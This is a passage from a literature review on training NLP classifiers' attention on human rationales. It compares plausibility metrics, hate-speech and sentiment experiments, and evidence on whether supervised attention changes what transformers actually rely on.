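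*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to supervising attention. It trains a model to select a subset of words and classify the text from those words alone. A language model rewrites the selected words to produce a version with a different label, and an added loss encourages the selections for the two versions to agree. Treviso and colleagues report that the selected words became more plausible and the model's behaviour easier to predict. The selections are not attention weights, however. On IMDB, the language model's edits fitted the new label about as often as human edits (93.2 and 93.4 per cent) when it could rewrite half of each text. But their edit distance, as a share of the text's length, was 0.66, against 0.14 for human edits, so they would be much less useful for locating the deciding words.

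No published work appears to have trained attention weights directly on the words that people edited, although the data exist. Kaushik and colleagues recorded the edited positions as ones and zeros, the same form as human highlights, but used them only to compare editors. When two people edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by 25.5 per cent on average, falling from 41.6 per cent for the shortest reviews to 16.2 per cent for the longest. There are evidently many ways to reverse a review's sentiment, and a single edit shows only one of them.

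Edits can also leave the most important word untouched. One worker changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", which reverses the sentiment without altering "fantastic". A target built from the changed positions would mark "supposed" in the edited review but nothing useful in the original.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show that incomplete edits can harm a classifier. If editors always reverse the label by changing the verb, for example from "eating" to "drinking", other valid clues, such as the number of children, stay the same in both versions and look as uninformative as spurious ones. For a simplified linear model, they proved that training on edits that cover less than about 77 per cent of the valid signal can be worse than training without edits. They then trained RoBERTa on SNLI pairs that people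 had edited only by inserting words. It scored 79.3 per cent on tests with inserted words, compared with 74.9 per cent for a model trained on ordinary examples. On tests where the edit changed a negation, it scored 55.0 per cent, compared with 69.3 per cent for the other model. An attention target built from the same insertions would probably have a similar risk, since it would draw attention away from any valid clue that the editors had left unchanged.

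## Does supervision bring attention closer to what people would highlight?

Researchers can use some human highlights to train a classifier and hold back others to check how well its heatmaps match them on new texts. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, provides common measures for this. Researchers can instead show people the heatmaps and ask what they think. Both approaches measure plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible even when the prediction is wrong.

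### Scoring a heatmap

Ranking measures depend on how high the marked words rank by attention, not on the size of the weights. Suppose a person marks "hate" and "dull" in a ten-word review, and these words rank second and fourth by attention. One measure, ROC AUC, is the share of marked-unmarked word pairs in which the marked word has more attention. "Hate" outranks seven of the eight unmarked words and "dull" outranks six, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81.

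A common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the average precision at the marked words, counting from the top of the ranking. One of the top two words is marked by the time we reach "hate", and two of the top four by "dull". Precision is 0.5 at both words, so the estimate is 0.50. The table compares this review with a 100-word review whose two marked words also rank second and fourth.

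| Measure | 10 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| AUC, random order | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC, random order | 0.37 | 0.06 |

AUC looks almost perfect for the longer review because the marked words outrank so many unmarked ones, although a reader would see the same two mistakes at the top. AUPRC stays the same, but the score expected by chance falls sharply, so AUPRC is better suited to comparing methods on one dataset than to comparing datasets.

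Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, used AUC to study unsupervised attention on e-SNLI, where annotators had highlighted 18 per cent of the words. They also designed a rule that scores each word by its similarity in meaning to the words of the other sentence, and it matched the human highlights better than the attention weights did. When they treated the words scoring above 0.7 under the rule as the correct ones, human highlights had an AUC of 0.65 and attention only 0.56, which is not far above chance and left plenty of room for improvement.

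Other measures require choosing a set of words first. *HateXplain* (2020), which introduced the dataset of that name, selects the five highest-scoring tokens because human highlights average about five. In the ten-word review, the top five would include both marked words and three others, giving a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and a token F1 of 0.57. Intersection over union (IOU) divides the number of words in both selections by the number in either, here 2/5, or 0.4. IOU F1 counts a highlight as a match only if its IOU exceeds 0.5, so the highlight in this example would not count.

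That threshold is demanding. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports an average IOU of 0.35 between annotators on HateXplain, so a typical annotator's highlights would fall below the threshold when compared with another annotator's. The choice of measure can also change which model scores best. Across roughly ten models trained on HateXplain, AUPRC had a correlation of 0.01 with IOU F1 and 0.50 with token F1.

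People still disagree when asked for ratings. In the same experiments, five people rated the plausibility of the highlights on 40 posts, using a scale from 1 to 5. For one post, four of them gave a 4 and the other gave a 3. But for a post mocking girls who join the Boy Scouts, where the highlights included "joining", "better" and "women", two people gave a 4 and the others gave 3, 2 and 1.

### Which explanations human judges preferred

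In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) asked people to compare supervised and unsupervised explanations. The supervised explanations came from Zhang and colleagues' 2016 network, which learns its sentence weights from rationales, and the unsupervised ones came from a network that learned them from the labels alone. Both networks turned each sentence into a vector using a convolutional network, which detects informative short phrases.

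They trained both networks on the 1,800 film reviews that Zaidan's annotators had highlighted and tested them on another 200. The reviews averaged 32 sentences, about eight of which contained a highlight. The best of several training runs reached 90.0 per cent accuracy with rationales and 88.5 per cent without, a difference of three test reviews.

Crowd workers then saw two copies of a review, in random order, along with its label. Each copy highlighted the three sentences to which one of the networks gave the most weight. The workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or answered that the two were equal. Strout and colleagues discarded answers from workers who failed a check question and required at least two of the remaining workers to agree. They used only the 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly. They separately compared the unsupervised network's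 highlights with three sentences chosen at random.

| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised against unsupervised | 72 (43%) | 34 (20%) | 60 (36%) |
| Unsupervised against random | 95 (57%) | 26 (16%) | 45 (27%) |

Workers preferred the supervised network in 68 per cent of the reviews where they had a preference. If neither network were better, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. Unsupervised attention was already much better than chance, even though random selection is a fairly strong baseline here. When eight of 32 sentences are highlighted, a random choice of three includes at least one highlighted sentence about 59 per cent of the time.

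The examples suggest what the workers liked. For one negative review, the unsupervised network gave the most weight to a sentence about characters selling drugs to raise money, while the supervised network favored a complaint that the jokes were obvious and mostly fell flat. Plot summaries reveal little about the reviewer's opinion, and training on human highlights evidently steered the network away from them.

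This is good evidence that supervision made the explanations more plausible, at least for whole sentences in film reviews. It is less direct evidence about attention over words, since the supervised weights are separate probabilities that don't sum to 1. It also shows little about what the network relied on. A worker can judge whether a sentence supports a label without knowing anything about the classifier, so a separate program trained to find opinionated sentences might also have won. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, cite the study as an example of work in which plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

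Leaving out misclassified reviews also matters. When Strout and colleagues looked at reviews that both networks got wrong, the supervised network tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the unsupervised network more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct one. They considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion, but if the pattern holds, the unsupervised network's less convincing explanations might be more useful to a moderator or doctor looking for a classifier's mistakes.

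### Conflicting scores on hate speech

On HateXplain, the effect of supervision depends on the model and the measure. The first four rows below come from experiments in the paper that introduced the dataset. The last comes from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, in which Eilertsen and colleagues supervised one of BERT's 144 heads.

| Model and attention | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
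|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, unsupervised | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 |
| Recurrent, supervised | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 |
| BERT, unsupervised | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 |
| BERT, final layer supervised | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 |
| BERT, one head supervised | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |

In the original experiments, supervision improved every plausibility score for the recurrent model and lowered every one for BERT. BERT's scores may have dropped because *HateXplain* used the supervision weight that gave the best classification performance, which need not be the best weight for plausibility.

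Supervising a single head quadrupled IOU F1 compared with unsupervised BERT, yet AUPRC was slightly lower. The threshold of 0.5 in IOU F1 partly explains this difference. For a single post, a token F1 of 0.497 corresponds to an IOU of about 0.33, and a token F1 of 0.651 to about 0.48, so a moderate improvement in overlap probably took many posts past the threshold. On average, 94 per cent of the tokens that the supervised head highlighted were in the human rationale, but it highlighted only 58 per cent of the tokens that people had marked. The head may therefore be good at choosing a few clear words and worse at ranking the rest, which would lower AUPRC.

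The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Without supervision, the head that Eilertsen and colleagues chose had an IOU F1 of 0.019, and its weights correlated slightly negatively with the human marks (−0.08). With a supervision weight of 100, the F1 rose to 0.572 and the correlation to 0.65. The loss can clearly reshape the head it targets, but that head's original weights are a weak baseline because nobody would have shown them to readers as an explanation.

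*Disagreeing Rationales* gives another reason to doubt IOU F1. Training the same method on randomly sampled tokens instead of human rationales raised IOU F1 slightly, from 0.539 to 0.557, though AUPRC fell from 0.753 to 0.681. If the random tokens could come from anywhere in a post, IOU F1 on this dataset hardly reflects whether the training target was good. On HateBRXplain, a similar dataset of Portuguese comments, random tokens did much worse than human rationales on both measures, with IOU F1 falling from 0.716 to 0.373.

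Attribution methods can also produce plausible highlights without supervision. On HateBRXplain, Eilertsen and colleagues compared their method with SHAP, an attribution method closely related to C-Shapley. SHAP reached an IOU F1 of 0.740 on a Portuguese model trained without attention supervision, compared with 0.716 for the supervised head. The supervised head had a slightly higher token F1 (0.745 against 0.736) and needed no extra computation after the prediction.

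### An entropy penalty, a heuristic and human rationales

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, compared three ways of making attention more plausible. They used a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer and added a different attention loss for each method. They tested the methods on e-SNLI, HateXplain and Yelp-Hat, which contains 3,482 restaurant reviews in which people highlighted the words that justified a positive or negative label. They repeated every run three times and measured plausibility mainly by AUPRC.

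The first method uses no target. It penalises the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when attention is spread out and low when a few words hold most of it:

$$L_{att} = -\sum_t a_t \log_n a_t$$

The penalty uses a logarithm whose base is the number of tokens, n, so it ranges from 0 when a single word has all the attention to 1 when attention is uniform, whatever the length of the text. For the earlier weights on "I hate this movie" (0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40), the penalty is 0.92.

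The formula does not favour any particular word. If H is the entropy measured with natural logarithms, the gradient raises the score of every word whose weight exceeds $e^{-H}$ and lowers the others. In this review $e^{-H}$ is 0.28, so "this" and "movie" would gain attention while "I" and "hate" would lose it. The penalty can improve plausibility only if attention already favours the right words. Meister and colleagues doubted the value of concentrated attention for a different reason, having found no evidence that it helps identify a small set of input words that influence the prediction, and some evidence that it makes this harder.

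The second method uses human rationales. Nguyen and colleagues found that supervising the attention weights directly did not work for their models, so they supervised a sigmoid of each attention score, $b_t = \sigma(s_t)$. These values need not sum to 1, so they can match any number of marks. With $m_t$ for the marks, as before, the formula they print as the loss is

$$J = \frac{\sum_t b_t m_t}{\sum_t b_t + \sum_t m_t - \sum_t b_t m_t}$$

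This is a continuous version of IOU (the Jaccard index). They chose it because ordinary losses would give too much influence to the many unmarked words. But J measures similarity, so it rises as the match improves. Suppose only "hate" is marked and the values for the other three words add up to 0.5. J is then 0.60 if the value for "hate" is 0.9, but 0.07 if it is 0.1. Minimising J would therefore push attention away from the marked word. The loss should be 1 − J, and the improved plausibility suggests that the experiments used something equivalent.

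The classifier still uses the softmax weights to make its prediction. Since a higher score raises both the sigmoid value and the softmax weight, the two rank the words in the same order. Supervising the sigmoid values can therefore improve the AUPRC of the softmax weights.

The third method replaces human rationales with a heuristic target. It gives zero weight to everything except nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up 73 per cent of the highlighted words in e-SNLI and more than 53 per cent in the other two datasets. For Yelp-Hat and HateXplain, it weights each remaining word by how often annotators highlighted it across the dataset. If they had highlighted "hate" 90 times and "movie" 10 times, the target for "I hate this movie" would be 0.9 for "hate" and 0.1 for "movie". For e-SNLI, it weights words by how similar they are in meaning to the words of the other sentence, as in the earlier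 study. A KL loss then pulls the attention weights towards the target.

Nguyen and colleagues call this semi-supervision, but on the two classification datasets it still needs human highlights to calculate the word frequencies. They suggest that a sentiment lexicon could be used instead, but they did not test one. The table shows how each method affected the model with one LSTM layer.

| Dataset | Entropy penalty | Heuristic | Human rationales |
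|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp-Hat | Unclear | More plausible | More plausible |
| HateXplain | More plausible | Little change | More plausible |
| e-SNLI | More plausible at first, then less accurate | More plausible | More plausible but less accurate |

The entry for the entropy penalty on Yelp-Hat is unclear because Nguyen and colleagues first describe a consistent improvement on all three datasets but later write that the penalty brought no improvement on Yelp-Hat.

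The heuristic did best on Yelp-Hat, where in some settings it produced more plausible attention than supervision with human rationales did. Restaurant reviewers tend to express opinions with the same words, such as "delicious", so a word that annotators often highlighted in other reviews is likely to matter in a new one. In HateXplain, the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another, and the heuristic, like a sentiment lexicon, cannot distinguish the two uses.

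The heuristic also limits how plausible the attention can become. When Nguyen and colleagues scored the heuristic against the human highlights, its AUPRC was 0.65 on Yelp-Hat-50, the part of the dataset with reviews of about 50 words, and 0.52 on HateXplain. As they increased the supervision weight, the model's AUPRC converged to these values. This is expected, because the KL loss trains the model to reproduce the heuristic's output, including its mistakes. Raising the limit would presumably take a better heuristic.

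These scores are hard to compare with those from other experiments on the same data. The heuristic's 0.52 is below even the 0.643 for unsupervised recurrent attention in the original HateXplain experiments. Differences in how researchers process the posts or combine the annotators' marks may explain some of this gap.

Supervising attention with human rationales lowered the F-score on e-SNLI, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the annotation instructions. Annotators had to focus on the less obvious words and skip any that appeared in both sentences. Yet repeated words often help determine whether one sentence follows from another. If "A man is playing a guitar outside" implies "A man is playing an instrument", the shared words help establish that both sentences describe the same event, even though the instructions favor "guitar" and "instrument". Nguyen and colleagues' classifier uses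 only an attention-weighted summary of each sentence, so moving attention away from the repeated words could remove useful evidence. The three-head method of Stacey and colleagues improved accuracy on the same task, perhaps partly because BERT's other heads could still attend to those words.

On e-SNLI, increasing the supervision weight beyond 0.06 did not bring attention any closer to the human highlights. This may be because some of the highlighted words aren't needed for the prediction, so the classification loss keeps the attention on them from increasing further.

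The entropy penalty was the most sensitive to its weight. On e-SNLI, a weight of 0.06 cut the F-score from 0.815 to about 0.793. At that weight, attention in one sentence pair about two children on a rug was concentrated on a single word in each sentence: "rug", which is at least relevant, and "with", which explains nothing. The heuristic improved plausibility on e-SNLI without a comparable loss of performance, so it was the safer choice there.

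### Why deeper recurrent encoders make attention less plausible

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of bidirectional LSTM layers below the attention layer, using one, three and five. Adding layers improved classification performance but made attention less plausible with all three methods. The number of layers affected plausibility more than the choice of method did.

The likely reason is that the mixing of information between words builds up from layer to layer. After one layer, the hidden state for "hate" still differs clearly from its neighbours. The next layer takes these already mixed states as its input and mixes them again. The attention layer can separate two words only by the difference between their hidden states. If it scores each state by its match with a query vector u, the ratio between two attention weights is

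$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = e^{\,u \cdot (h_i - h_j)}$$

As the hidden states become more similar, the ratio approaches 1 and attention becomes flat.

A much simplified encoder shows how quickly this can happen. Each layer replaces a word's state with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. At the start, only "hate", in the middle of a long sentence, carries any signal. Each attention score is four times the signal at that position.

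| Layers | Signal at "hate" | Signal at the next word | Ratio of attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.2 |

A real LSTM learns what to keep and what to pass on, so it doesn't have to blur the words this evenly. But the classification loss does little to keep them distinct, since a prediction about the whole text can be correct even if every position carries the same information. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the deeper encoders keep the features useful for classification and suppress those that attention would need to distinguish the words. They do not report how similar the hidden states became, so this explanation is untested in their models.

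An attention loss may counteract the flattening by making the query vector larger, but this magnifies all the remaining differences between scores, including those unrelated to the marked words. The loss can also change the encoder so that marked words stand out, but it then competes with the classification loss for the same hidden states. The entropy penalty has an additional problem, because when attention is nearly flat, small accidental differences determine which words it favours.

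Nguyen and colleagues doubt that attention in deep transformers can be plausible. In preliminary experiments with models like BERT, they found little prospect of a single layer or head giving plausible explanations. But supervision can evidently create such a head, as Eilertsen and colleagues obtained similar plausibility from each of BERT's layers 6 to 11. Transformers also add each layer's input back to its output, which helps keep individual words distinct and may make the models less prone to this kind of blurring. Even without supervision, BERT's attention had a higher AUPRC than the recurrent model's in the original HateXplain experiments (0.778 against 0.643), so the effect of depth in stacked LSTMs may not carry over to transformers.

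## Does the classifier use the words its supervised attention points to?

Supervision can make attention match the marked words better without changing the rest of the classifier. Researchers can test whether the classifier relies more on those words by scoring them with attribution methods that were not used in training. If the classifier now relies more on "hate" in "I hate this movie", those methods should also rank "hate" higher than they did before supervision. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2025) reports the most detailed test of this kind on text classifiers.

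### Local and global attribution methods

The usual way to read an explanation from a transformer's attention is to average the special token's top-layer weights over the heads. This method is local, because it describes how one layer combines its inputs but not how earlier layers produced them. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated that after the first layer alone, a word's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6 per cent, although the word was still the largest single contributor.

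Global methods try to trace the prediction back to the words themselves. The simplest is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, built entirely from attention weights. Rollout assumes that half of each new vector comes through the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, and half through attention. If $A^l$ is the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, the method computes

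$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5\,A^l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^L \hat{A}^{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}^1$$

The special token's row of R estimates how much of its final vector comes from each word.

Suppose that in a two-layer model the special token's top-layer attention is 0.7 on "hate" and 0.1 on each of the other three words. In the layer below, the position of "hate" gives 0.9 of its attention to "movie" and 0.1 to itself, while every other word attends only to itself. According to rollout, the vector at "hate" is then 55 per cent "hate" and 45 per cent "movie". Leaving aside what the special token keeps of its own earlier vector, the two methods give:

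| Word | Top-layer attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| hate | 0.70 | 0.385 |
| this | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| movie | 0.10 | 0.415 |

A heatmap of the top layer would highlight "hate", although slightly more of the information came from "movie".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They compared how raw attention and rollout ranked the words with the effect of blanking out one word at a time. The average correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the final layer and 0.71 for rollout. On a small BERT model trained on SST, however, neither method agreed much with input gradients (0.09 and 0.13), so rollout may be a poor guide to which words a sentiment classifier uses.

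Rollout treats attention weights as measures of influence, which is a weakness because a large weight on a short vector may contribute less than a small weight on a long one. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) addresses this with a method called ALTI, which splits a layer's output at each position into one vector per input position and gives more credit to vectors closer to the full output. It then multiplies these credits through the layers, as rollout does with attention weights. Attention weights still enter the calculation as a factor in each vector.

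Reducing each vector to one number also discards information. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps the vectors whole. It writes the vector at every position as a sum with one part for each word in the text, and passes all the parts through every layer. The feed-forward network in each layer makes this difficult because its activation function is not linear. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the unit's actual input and output. If a unit receives 5 from "hate" and −2 from "movie", and turns the total of 3 into 2.4, the slope is 0.8 and the two words get credits of 4 and −1.6. The parts therefore still add up to the true output. DecompX also passes the parts through the classification head (the final layers that convert the special token's vector into a label), which gives each word a positive or negative share of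 the score for a label.

Input-times-gradient multiplies each word's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. As *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains, this approximates how the output would change if the embedding were set to zero. The approximation can fail because an inactive unit may carry information even though its gradient is zero.

| Method | Layers covered | Feed-forward networks | Classification head |
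|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | Top only | No | No |
| Rollout | All | No | No |
| ALTI | All | No | No |
| DecompX | All | Yes | Optional |
| Input-times-gradient | All | Yes | Yes |

### Supervising the top layer

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a transformer designed for long texts, on 6,920 sentences from SST. They supervised the top-layer attention with an absolute-error loss and a supervision weight of 1, and trained each version from 15 random starting points. They used AUC to compare each method's scores with the SST rationales. The table gives AUC out of 100, so a random order would score 50.

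| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Both losses | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Attention loss only | 89.0 | 29.6 | 53.2 | 78.2 | 52.0 |

Without supervision, top-layer attention ranked the marked words lower than a random order would. Adding the attention loss raised its AUC by 43 points, but the AUC hardly changed for rollout, input-times-gradient, or DecompX with the classification head.

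ALTI is the exception, with a rise of 5.5 points. That is too large to be chance variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of under three points. But the last row of the table suggests that much of the rise comes from how ALTI is calculated. The models in that row never trained on sentiment labels, so their scores cannot reflect which words they use to judge sentiment, yet ALTI rose to 78.2. ALTI's calculation includes the top-layer attention weights, so shifting them changes its scores directly. DecompX uses the same weights but also tracks the vectors' contents, and its AUC fell.

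The layer-by-layer results support the same conclusion. When Ferreira and colleagues scored each layer separately, they found that supervision had made the top layer more plausible and left the lower ones unchanged. They also measured how closely each method's scores for the same text agreed between a supervised and an unsupervised model, using the agreement between pairs of unsupervised models as a baseline. Agreement clearly differed from this baseline only for the supervised attention.

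The pattern held on 50 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, for which Ferreira and colleagues produced rationales by correcting highlights from a language model. Supervision on SST raised the AUC of attention from 51.9 to 69.7. The AUC of ALTI rose from 66.2 to 67.4, and that of DecompX with the head fell from 59.5 to 59.1.

### How the loss can fall while the evidence stays the same

The two-layer example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the classifier depends on "movie" and the attention target is "hate". If a lower layer copies information about "movie" to the position of "hate", the top layer can attend to "hate" and still pass that information to the special token. Since lower layers mix information between positions anyway, the model may need to change very little.

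Information can also bypass the supervised attention through the residual connection. The special token attends to the text in every layer, so in a 12-layer model its vector can gather information from the text in 11 layers before the supervised one. The residual connection carries that information past the top layer's attention. The top-layer weights then control only the last addition to a vector that may already determine the label.

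Ferreira and colleagues describe this as "hacking" the loss, meaning that the model does the implausible computation in layers that the loss does not cover. The layer-by-layer results support this general account, but they don't show whether the information was copied between words or gathered early by the special token.

Either way, this happens because the loss is local. Supervising rollout instead would act directly on the attention weights of every layer, leaving fewer places for the original computation to continue. This did not work when Ferreira and colleagues added a rollout loss to the classification loss. The AUC of rollout rose only from 27.9 to 28.7, apparently because matching the rationales in every layer conflicted with classification. They had also chosen the settings that gave the best classification loss, which favours models that largely ignore a loss term that conflicts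 with classification.

### Forcing the explanation to match

To see what would happen if the model had no choice, Ferreira and colleagues turned the explanation loss into a constraint. They first trained models on the explanation loss alone to find out how low it could go. They then minimised the classification loss while requiring the explanation loss to stay close to that level, b. In the standard form of such a problem, the supervision weight μ is no longer fixed:

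$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\mu \ge 0}\ \ L_{task} + \mu\,(L_{expl} - b)$$

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters. While the explanation loss is above b, μ grows, so training puts more weight on reducing that loss. Once the loss is below b, μ shrinks and the weight shifts back toward classification.

| What the constraint applies to | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head |
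|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Input-times-gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |

Constraining top-layer attention still changed little except attention itself and ALTI, so too small a supervision weight doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Constraining rollout moved every method towards the rationales, including DecompX, which rose by 18 points. DecompX also rose on the Yelp reviews, from 59.5 to 65.5. This is fairly strong evidence that the rollout models drew more of their information from the marked words. It also shows that these attribution methods can detect such a change when it is large.

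Constraining input-times-gradient had a smaller effect on DecompX, and training was unstable. Only about one run in three achieved both a low classification loss and a low explanation loss, so Ferreira and colleagues trained extra models to get 15 that did.

### Reliance on marked words and accuracy on new kinds of text

Researchers, including Joshi and colleagues in *ER-Test*, have reported that supervised classifiers do better on out-of-domain data, and have often attributed this to greater reliance on the words in human rationales. The experiment can test that explanation. The table gives average F1 scores for models trained on SST. "Movies" is a set of 399 long film reviews.

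| Training | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention loss added | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout loss added | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Attention constrained | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout constrained | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

Adding the attention loss raised the average on all four out-of-domain sets by between 0.2 and 2.1 points, mostly because there were fewer bad runs. On Movies, the standard deviation across runs fell from 4.4 points to 2.4.

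But DecompX showed no greater reliance on the marked words in these models. The models with an added rollout loss gained almost as much, although even their supervised rollout scores had moved by no more than a point. Something about the added loss seems to have helped, but greater reliance on the rationales is an unlikely explanation.

The constrained rollout models relied more on the marked words but scored worse than unsupervised models on every dataset. Constraining top-layer attention gave the closest match between attention and the rationales in the experiment, but it removed the out-of-domain gains. Ferreira and colleagues also found that, across individual runs, plausibility on neither SST nor the new texts predicted which models would classify the new texts well.

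These results are good evidence against the claim that reliance on rationale words caused the gains, but weaker evidence that such reliance is harmful. The constrained rollout models may have lost general accuracy rather than robustness. They lost 3.3 points on SST itself but only 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other datasets, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar text narrowed. They were also more consistent across runs than the unsupervised models.

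The constraint is also stricter than requiring a classifier to rely on the right words, because it requires equal weight on each of the ten or so marked words in an SST snippet. A rule chose those words, so some probably matter little and some important words are probably missing. A classifier that put most of its weight on two decisive marked words would violate the constraint, even though readers would consider those words good reasons for its prediction. A looser global loss, such as one that only required marked words to receive most of the rollout weight, might reduce accuracy less. Ferreira and colleagues didn't try one, and they leave open how much a classifier should rely on the rationales.

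### Could the attribution methods have missed a real change?

The case against top-layer supervision depends on attribution scores that hardly changed after supervision, and the methods that produce these scores are imperfect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics behind the methods, cites an earlier comparison in which the median rank correlation between them was below 0.5. It argues that such disagreement is often unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. The disagreement is less of a problem here because Ferreira and colleagues compared each method's scores before and after supervision, so they did not need the methods to agree about which word matters most.

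A method could still miss the particular change that supervision produced. DecompX treats the attention weights as fixed, so it ignores a word's influence on where other words attend. If supervision made "not" more important by changing the attention around it, DecompX could miss this. Input-times-gradient does respond to such effects, but its AUC was about 50 before supervision, which suggests that it was not identifying the marked words well to begin with. Rollout's AUC started well below 50. That leaves ALTI and DecompX as the most informative methods. Ferreira and colleagues also found these two the most faithful when they removed or kept the highest-scoring words and measured the effect on the prediction.

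Attribution methods can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined attribution to a model's internal features, not to words. In one part of the experiment, three attribution methods correlated with each other at between 0.42 and 0.80, but all three corresponded poorly with the effects of intervening on the features. If that also holds for words, several methods could miss the same change.

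The experiment is also limited to one task, sentiment classification, and one pretrained model. ALTI and DecompX needed too much time or memory for the long film reviews, so the out-of-domain comparison with these methods uses only the 50 short Yelp reviews. Ferreira and colleagues argue that other tasks would probably give similar results because the weakness lies in the loss itself. That is plausible for any loss on top-layer attention, but less obviously true when the loss covers several layers or when the attention layer is the only route from the text to the prediction, as in the recurrent classifiers discussed earlier.

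### Later evidence

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with ALTI and DecompX on another task. In the closest work, Herrewijnen and colleagues found that SHAP explanations of BERT and DeBERTa did not follow changes in attention, but the explanations also did not reflect a change in behaviour that was clear from the models' test scores. Other recent work does not test the question. For example, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* takes its explanations from the same attention that it supervises, so their closer match to human highlights cannot show whether an independent method would also find a closer match.

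A study of hate speech classification provides a partial counterexample. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, trained RoBERTa on HateXplain with an extra output that predicts, from each token's final vector, whether people had marked that token as part of a rationale. They evaluated the model with integrated gradients and SHAP, neither of which was used in this training. Attributions from both methods matched the human rationales more closely afterwards, with AUPRC rising from 0.55 to 0.58 for integrated gradients and from 0.47 to 0.50 for SHAP.

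The gains are small, and Talukdar and colleagues do not report how much they vary across training runs. They also report an accuracy for ordinary RoBERTa of 69 per cent in one comparison and 75 per cent in another, without explaining the difference. If the result holds up, it may be because the extra loss acts on the token vectors and not on attention weights. To predict the marks, the encoder has to represent the difference between marked and unmarked words, and the classifier can then use that difference. It may not do so, however, since the special token could still draw on other information.

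The most direct test of behaviour was done on images. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added cues that predicted the label in training, such as a coloured square in the corner. They could then measure how well a classifier did when shown only the clothing or only the cue, so they did not have to rely on attribution methods to find out what it used.

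Some of the losses pushed the classifier's input gradients towards the clothing. These losses raised the clothing's share of the explanation by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with the cues scrambled by at most 1.6 points. Training the classifier on extra images that showed only the clothing improved the explanations less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It reduced reliance on the cues most consistently where they could be cut out cleanly.

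The losses on input gradients also improved other gradient-based explanations, while explanations based on altering the image improved less. A related attribution method can therefore move towards the target even when the classifier's behaviour changes little, which matters for the test that Ferreira and colleagues used. In one case, Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their losses on images of clothing with a highly predictive coloured square. The classifier relied more on the clothing and became more accurate when the squares were scrambled. Its explanations became more plausible, but tests that altered parts of the image showed that they became less faithful. This is probably because the explanations had shifted towards the clothing more than the classifier had, so they gave too little weight to the square, which the classifier still partly used.

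## Is it the choice of words that helps, or any added loss?

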